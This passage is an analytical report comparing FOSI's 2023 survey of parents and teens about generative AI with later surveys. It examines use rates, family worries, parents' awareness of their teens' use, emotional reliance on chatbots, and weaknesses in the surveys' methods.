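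Parents were somewhat more interested in learning about risks than benefits. In the United States, 55% wanted to know more about the risks and 49% about the benefits. American and German parents preferred to learn from online classes, and Japanese parents from in-person classes. American and German teens generally preferred social media, while Japanese teens also wanted in-person classes.

### FOSI's advice

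FOSI advised parents to stay informed about generative AI, talk openly with their teens, teach them about both risks and benefits, and try the tools themselves. It also encouraged parents to use AI to improve their own skills and to make sure their teens' use did not replace basic skills or creativity.

The advice to talk has the best support, because many parents said they lacked information and the totals for parents and teens often differed on how teens used the tools. The warning about basic skills reflects parents' fears, but Kantar did not test whether using AI weakened thinking. The advice to try the tools has less support. FOSI did not compare parents who used AI with parents who did not, so the study cannot show whether using a chatbot helps parents guide teenagers.

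For companies, FOSI recommended:

- making tools available in more languages and designing them with children in mind
- explaining clearly how the tools work and where their data comes from
- agreeing on best practices across the industry
- consulting researchers, nonprofits, marginalised groups and others
- working with policymakers on research that could inform legislation

The call for clear explanations follows from the demand for data transparency, and designing for children fits Americans' wish for more age-appropriate settings. Supporting more languages would make sense if FOSI is right that a shortage of Japanese-language tools held back awareness in Japan, but Kantar did not test that explanation. The other recommendations are reasonable, but come more from FOSI's general approach to online safety than from what parents or teens said in the survey.

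FOSI also suggested that companies were well placed to "alleviate certain concerns and reduce skepticism". Better explanations from companies might help with doubts about accuracy but would do little about job loss, the leading worry in five of the six groups. FOSI did not write a set of recommendations for governments or schools, even though German and Japanese teens thought government was most responsible for safety and German teens thought school courses would do most to ease their concerns.

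## How the study was reported and what other surveys found

### Coverage in the press and at Brookings

FOSI's study got modest coverage in a newspaper column, a think-tank podcast and a short trade-press item. The column, the trade item and the podcast's written summary all left out that Google had paid for the work and that Kantar had excluded parents who had never heard of generative AI. Anyone who relied on them saw the claim that parents knew as much as their teens but didn't learn about this exclusion, which weakens the claim most.

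Magid gave the fullest account, in the *Mercury News*, and found it "most surprising" that 45% of American teens thought their parents knew more about generative AI than they did. In guessing about news coverage, Magid assumed that the parents really did know more.

The column also contains some slips. Magid wrote that 73% of American parents "mostly" used generative AI for analytical tasks. FOSI's figure is the share of users who had done such tasks at all, and 67% of the same parents had done creative tasks, so the two figures cannot both describe what parents mostly did. Magid also said the column would focus on the American answers, but it listed "growing dependency on genAI" as the fifth-ranked worry for both generations. That worry was not in the top five for American parents or teens. The list is probably FOSI's ranking for the three countries together.

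MediaPost's *Most Parents Feel OK About Teen Usage Of Generative AI* lists the same five parental worries in the same order, which suggests that both drew on FOSI's own summary. The three-sentence item reports that about two-thirds of parents felt positive about their teens' use, but does not describe how Kantar chose the parents.

Magid's reminder that the survey measured perceived risks came from experience. In 1994, before there was much research, Magid wrote a booklet, *Child Safety on the Information Highway*, which missed some of the problems that later emerged. FOSI's list of worries could also miss problems, and an item's low rank shows only that few people chose it.

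Both guests on the Brookings podcast, Balkam and Sundby, came from the organisations behind the study, so there was no outside critic. In their written summary, Turner Lee and colleagues go beyond the results in several places. They say that hesitation about the technology abounds in Germany and Japan, but German parents were slightly more likely than American parents to feel positive about their teens' use (70% against 66%). They also attribute the alignment between American parents and teens to the acceptance of generative AI in daily life. The survey could not test that explanation, and parents' estimates came closest to their teens' reports in Japan, where the fewest people used the tools.

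The summary also highlights the "utility" of generative AI for teens' mental health as a reason for more positive responses to the technology. Kantar did not measure whether anyone who turned to AI for emotional support felt better afterwards.

### Common Sense Media's poll of May 2023

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, polled Americans three months before Kantar's survey. Its *New Poll Finds Parents Lag Behind Kids on AI* (2023) reported that 58% of students aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT, compared with 30% of parents. FOSI's American figures for generative AI were 67% of teens and 64% of parents. The surveys differ by 9 percentage points on young people but by 34 on parents, so a good explanation of the difference has to apply mainly to parents.

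Common Sense Media's announcement describes the 30% in two ways. The subheading gives it as the share of parents who had used ChatGPT, but the text describes parents who had "used ChatGPT or heard a lot about it". The text also gives two figures for students, 58% and 54%, which suggests that the survey asked about use and awareness separately, with 58% for use. If the 30% includes parents who had only heard about ChatGPT, fewer than 30% had used it, and the difference from FOSI's finding is even larger.

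Kantar's screening rule is the most obvious explanation, because it applied only to parents, but it probably isn't enough by itself. If none of the excluded parents had used the tools, Kantar would have had to exclude 53% of eligible parents to raise a true figure of 30% to 64%. That is far more than the fifth or so that seems plausible.

Question wording probably explains some of the rest. Common Sense Media asked about one product, while Kantar asked about a whole class of software that some respondents may have confused with older tools such as Google Translate. Two later surveys of young people show how much the breadth of a question can matter. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), published that autumn, drew on another Common Sense Media survey,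 of 1,211 Americans in the same age range. NPR reported that nearly two in three of them used AI chatbots (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). The two results differ by about 20 points, far more than chance would produce in samples of that size.

A broader question should raise the figures for both generations, though, and the 2023 figures for young people were only 9 points apart. It would have raised the parents' figure more if parents were more likely to count search or translation software as generative AI. That is possible, since parents in FOSI's survey reported more analytical tasks than teens did, and the survey's list of analytical tasks included both search and translation.

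More parents had a chance to try the tools between May and August, which may also have helped them catch up, but their use would have had to grow much faster than their children's. The difference in age ranges explains very little. Only Common Sense Media included students aged 12 and 18, and the parents of those students are much like the parents of other teenagers.

Common Sense Media's figure is therefore the better estimate of how many American parents had used ChatGPT in spring 2023, while FOSI's figure describes a more interested group a few months later. Common Sense Media's announcement does not give the poll's sample size or dates, so even its 30% figure is somewhat uncertain.

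The polls also give different impressions of what families feared. Common Sense Media reported that 66% had a major concern about children becoming too dependent on AI for school, and 60% about cheating. Dependency did not reach FOSI's top five for American parents or teens, and cheating was not on its list. People who rate each worry separately can call all of them serious, while FOSI's respondents apparently had to choose a few. Both polls found enthusiasm for using AI to learn. In the Common Sense Media poll, 77% of parents and 92% of students were interested in AI tools for education.

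### How much teens' use grew

Later American surveys make FOSI's 67% for teens look high as well. In July 2026, FOSI published the fourth wave of a different survey, which the research company Ipsos conducts for it twice a year. It reported that 72% of American children aged 10 to 17 used AI in spring 2026, compared with 74% in autumn 2025. The autumn 2025 figure was 13 points higher than a year earlier, which implies 61% in autumn 2024.

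Use among young Americans is unlikely to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, when the tools were spreading, even though the survey figures are 67% for 2023 and 61% for 2024. The later survey included children as young as 10, which would lower its figure, and the absence of some families from Kantar's sample probably raised the 2023 figure.

Pew Research Center had fewer such gaps in its survey of 1,458 American parent-and-teen pairs in September and October 2025. Ipsos drew the parents from a panel it recruits by random sampling, and it supplies internet access to members who lack it. Pew found that 64% of teens aged 13 to 17 used AI chatbots, 3 points below FOSI's figure for generative AI two years earlier. Pew's narrower wording may explain part of the difference, but the two figures together make it hard to believe that 67% of all American teens had used generative AI by August 2023.

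### Whether parents now underestimate their teens' use

In FOSI's 2023 study, American parents put their teens' "overall" use of generative AI 9 percentage points higher than the teens did. In every other American comparison in the table, the parents' figure is lower than the teens'.

| Survey | Children's age | Use in question | Children's report | Parents' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2023, US | 12 to 18 | Child has used ChatGPT for school | 50% | 26% |
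| FOSI, August 2023, US | 13 to 17 | "Overall" use of generative AI, undefined | 45% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025, US | 13 to 17 | Teen ever uses AI chatbots | 64% | 51% |
| FOSI, spring 2026, US and Australia | 10 to 17 | Child used generative AI in the past week | 38% | 27% |

A difference in method is more likely than a change in parents' awareness to explain why Kantar's survey found parents overestimating their teens' AI use while later surveys found them underestimating it. In the May 2023 poll, conducted before Kantar's survey began, only about half as many parents knew of their child's use for school as students reported such use.

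The screening rule accounts for part of that difference. A parent who has never heard of generative AI is very unlikely to report that a teen uses it, so the rule excludes some of the parents most likely to miss their teen's use. By 2025 the same rule would have had little effect, because only 4% of parents in the Pew Research Center survey had not heard of chatbots. Excluding them would raise the share of parents who thought their teen used chatbots from 51% to 53%.

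How unsure parents are counted matters much more. Pew asked parents, "As far as you know, does your teen ever use AI chatbots?" 51% said yes, 18% said no, and 28% were not sure. Of the parents who said yes or no, 74% thought their teen used chatbots, compared with the 64% of teens who said they did. If the unsure parents had been made to guess and half had said yes, the parents' total would have been 65%.

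Pew's 13-point gap therefore comes from parents who don't know whether their teen uses chatbots, not from a large number who wrongly believe their teen doesn't. FOSI did not publish the wording of its 2023 question or say how it handled parents who were unsure. If those parents had to guess, or if FOSI left them out, the parents in its survey could have appeared to overestimate their teens' use even though they knew no more than the parents in Pew's.

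FOSI's 2026 figures are narrower still because they cover only use in the past week. A parent may know that a child uses generative AI but not whether the child used it that week. The sample had 1,000 parents and 1,000 children in the United States, and 1,003 of each in Australia. FOSI did not state in its announcement whether the parents and children came from the same households, or whether the 38% and 27% combine both countries. It applied no weights and described the findings as the opinions of the respondents only.

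The 38% is also not comparable with the 72% of American children in the same survey who used AI. If the 38% combines the two countries, the two figures could measure the same thing only if fewer than 5% of Australian children used AI. The 72% almost certainly covers a longer period than a week.

Parents in that survey also reported less social media use by their children than the children did. Scrolling was reported by 46% of parents and 54% of children, and posting by 30% and 38%. The gap for AI was 3 points wider than either of these, so most of it may come from parents generally missing what children do online. Children might also overstate their use. But Pew's teens, like Kantar's, answered after their parents, and if they played down their use, parents missed even more than the figures show.

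None of these later surveys included German or Japanese families, so they cannot show whether German parents still overestimate their teens' use, as they did by the widest margin in 2023, or whether Japanese use has caught up. FOSI's *Research* page lists 19 November 2026 as the release date for *Coming of Age*, a new report on how teens and parents deal with AI chatbots.

### What teens worried about in 2025

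FOSI's 2025 study also asked teens about their worries, but it used a different group and a different question. In July and August, TeenVoice, a company that surveys young people, polled 1,000 Americans aged 15 to 18 who had used generative AI in the previous six months. Each chose a single "biggest concern". Loss of critical thinking came first at 19%, followed by the effect on future generations at 15%. Only 7% had no concerns.

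In 2023, job loss was the top concern among American teens, at 42%, and critical thinking was not in their top five. The percentages are not comparable with those from 2025, when teens could choose only one answer, but the rankings are somewhat more informative. In 2025, 25% of girls and 13% of boys chose critical thinking as their biggest concern, while 9% of girls and 16% of boys chose damage to the job market. Critical thinking must therefore have ranked above jobs overall, although jobs came slightly ahead among boys.

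Pew Research Center found a similar order when it asked teens who expected AI to harm society to explain why in their own words, rather than choose from a list. About a third (34%) mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, a quarter mentioned jobs, and about one in ten mentioned misinformation. The result describes only these teens, who were 26% of the sample. Still, thinking skills ranked ahead of jobs in two surveys with different methods, which makes it plausible that teens' concerns have shifted since 2023. Such a shift would bring them closer to American parents, who already ranked critical thinking second in 2023.

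In FOSI's 2025 survey, 42% of teens who used generative AI had used it to cheat on a school assignment, 45% had not, and the rest were unsure or preferred not to answer. Teens were first reminded that their answers were confidential, which probably made them more willing to admit cheating. The figures depend on each teen's own definition of cheating, and some in the focus groups had handed in AI-written work without realising that others might consider it cheating. One 17-year-old used AI to finish in half an hour what would have taken one or two hours, but thought she would have learned more by doing it all herself.

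### Confiding in chatbots

In the same survey, 42% of teen users had talked with an AI chatbot about their feelings. This looks like a steep rise from 2023, when FOSI reported only that at least 15% of each group had used generative AI for emotional support. It also looks far higher than the 12% in Pew's survey a few months later.

Much of the difference comes from who answered and what they were asked. Pew's 12% covers all teens, and would be about 19% among those who used chatbots. When FOSI asked the users in its survey to select all the ways they used generative AI, 21% chose mental health, which is close to Pew's 19% and half of FOSI's 42%. A teen who once complained to a chatbot about a bad day has talked about feelings, but might not call that a mental health use or emotional support. The 42% is a reasonable estimate of how many older teen users had ever talked to AI about feelings,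 and the figures near 20% are better estimates of how many turned to it for help.

The interviews from 2025 support FOSI's earlier suggestion that teens value a chatbot's impartiality. One 16-year-old who didn't have a therapist used AI as one because a friend would take her side. Others said they didn't want to burden people. LGBTQ+ teens were more likely to have talked about their feelings (53%) than other teens (35%).

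Parents were much less comfortable with the idea. In the Pew Research Center survey, 18% would be OK with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 58% would not, making it the only one of eight uses that a majority opposed. In FOSI's 2023 study, 37% of American parents preferred AI to a human for their own sensitive topics, though the question made them choose between the two. Parents may well accept this use of AI for themselves but not for their children.

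### Parents as guides

FOSI predicted in 2023 that parents' lead in knowledge would not last. None of the later surveys repeated the question about who knew more, but in 2025 FOSI asked teen users of generative AI who was most responsible for teaching them about it. Only 8% named parents or caregivers, while 28% named themselves, 17% their peers and 16% their schools. Of these teens, 57% said their parents had set no rules for it at home.

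Teens who learn to use chatbots from friends may still look to their parents for safety and for help when something goes wrong. In FOSI's 2026 survey, 92% of children and 91% of parents said that parents were responsible for teaching children about online safety. The question was about the internet in general, and respondents could apparently name more than one party, because 42% of Americans and 64% of Australians also named teachers.

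Families may not have been talking less about AI in 2025 than in 2023, even though the survey figures fell. In FOSI's 2023 survey, 67% of American parents had talked to their teen about generative AI. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 54% had ever talked to theirs about chatbots. If Kantar had excluded a fifth of parents from FOSI's survey, and none of them had talked to their teen about generative AI, the 2023 figure for all parents would also have been 54%. In Pew's survey, 56% of parents earning at least $75,000 a year had talked to their teen, compared with 43% of those earning under $30,000. Parents in the lower-income group were also less likely to have the fast internet that Kantar required.

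Children give similar accounts. In the June 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.
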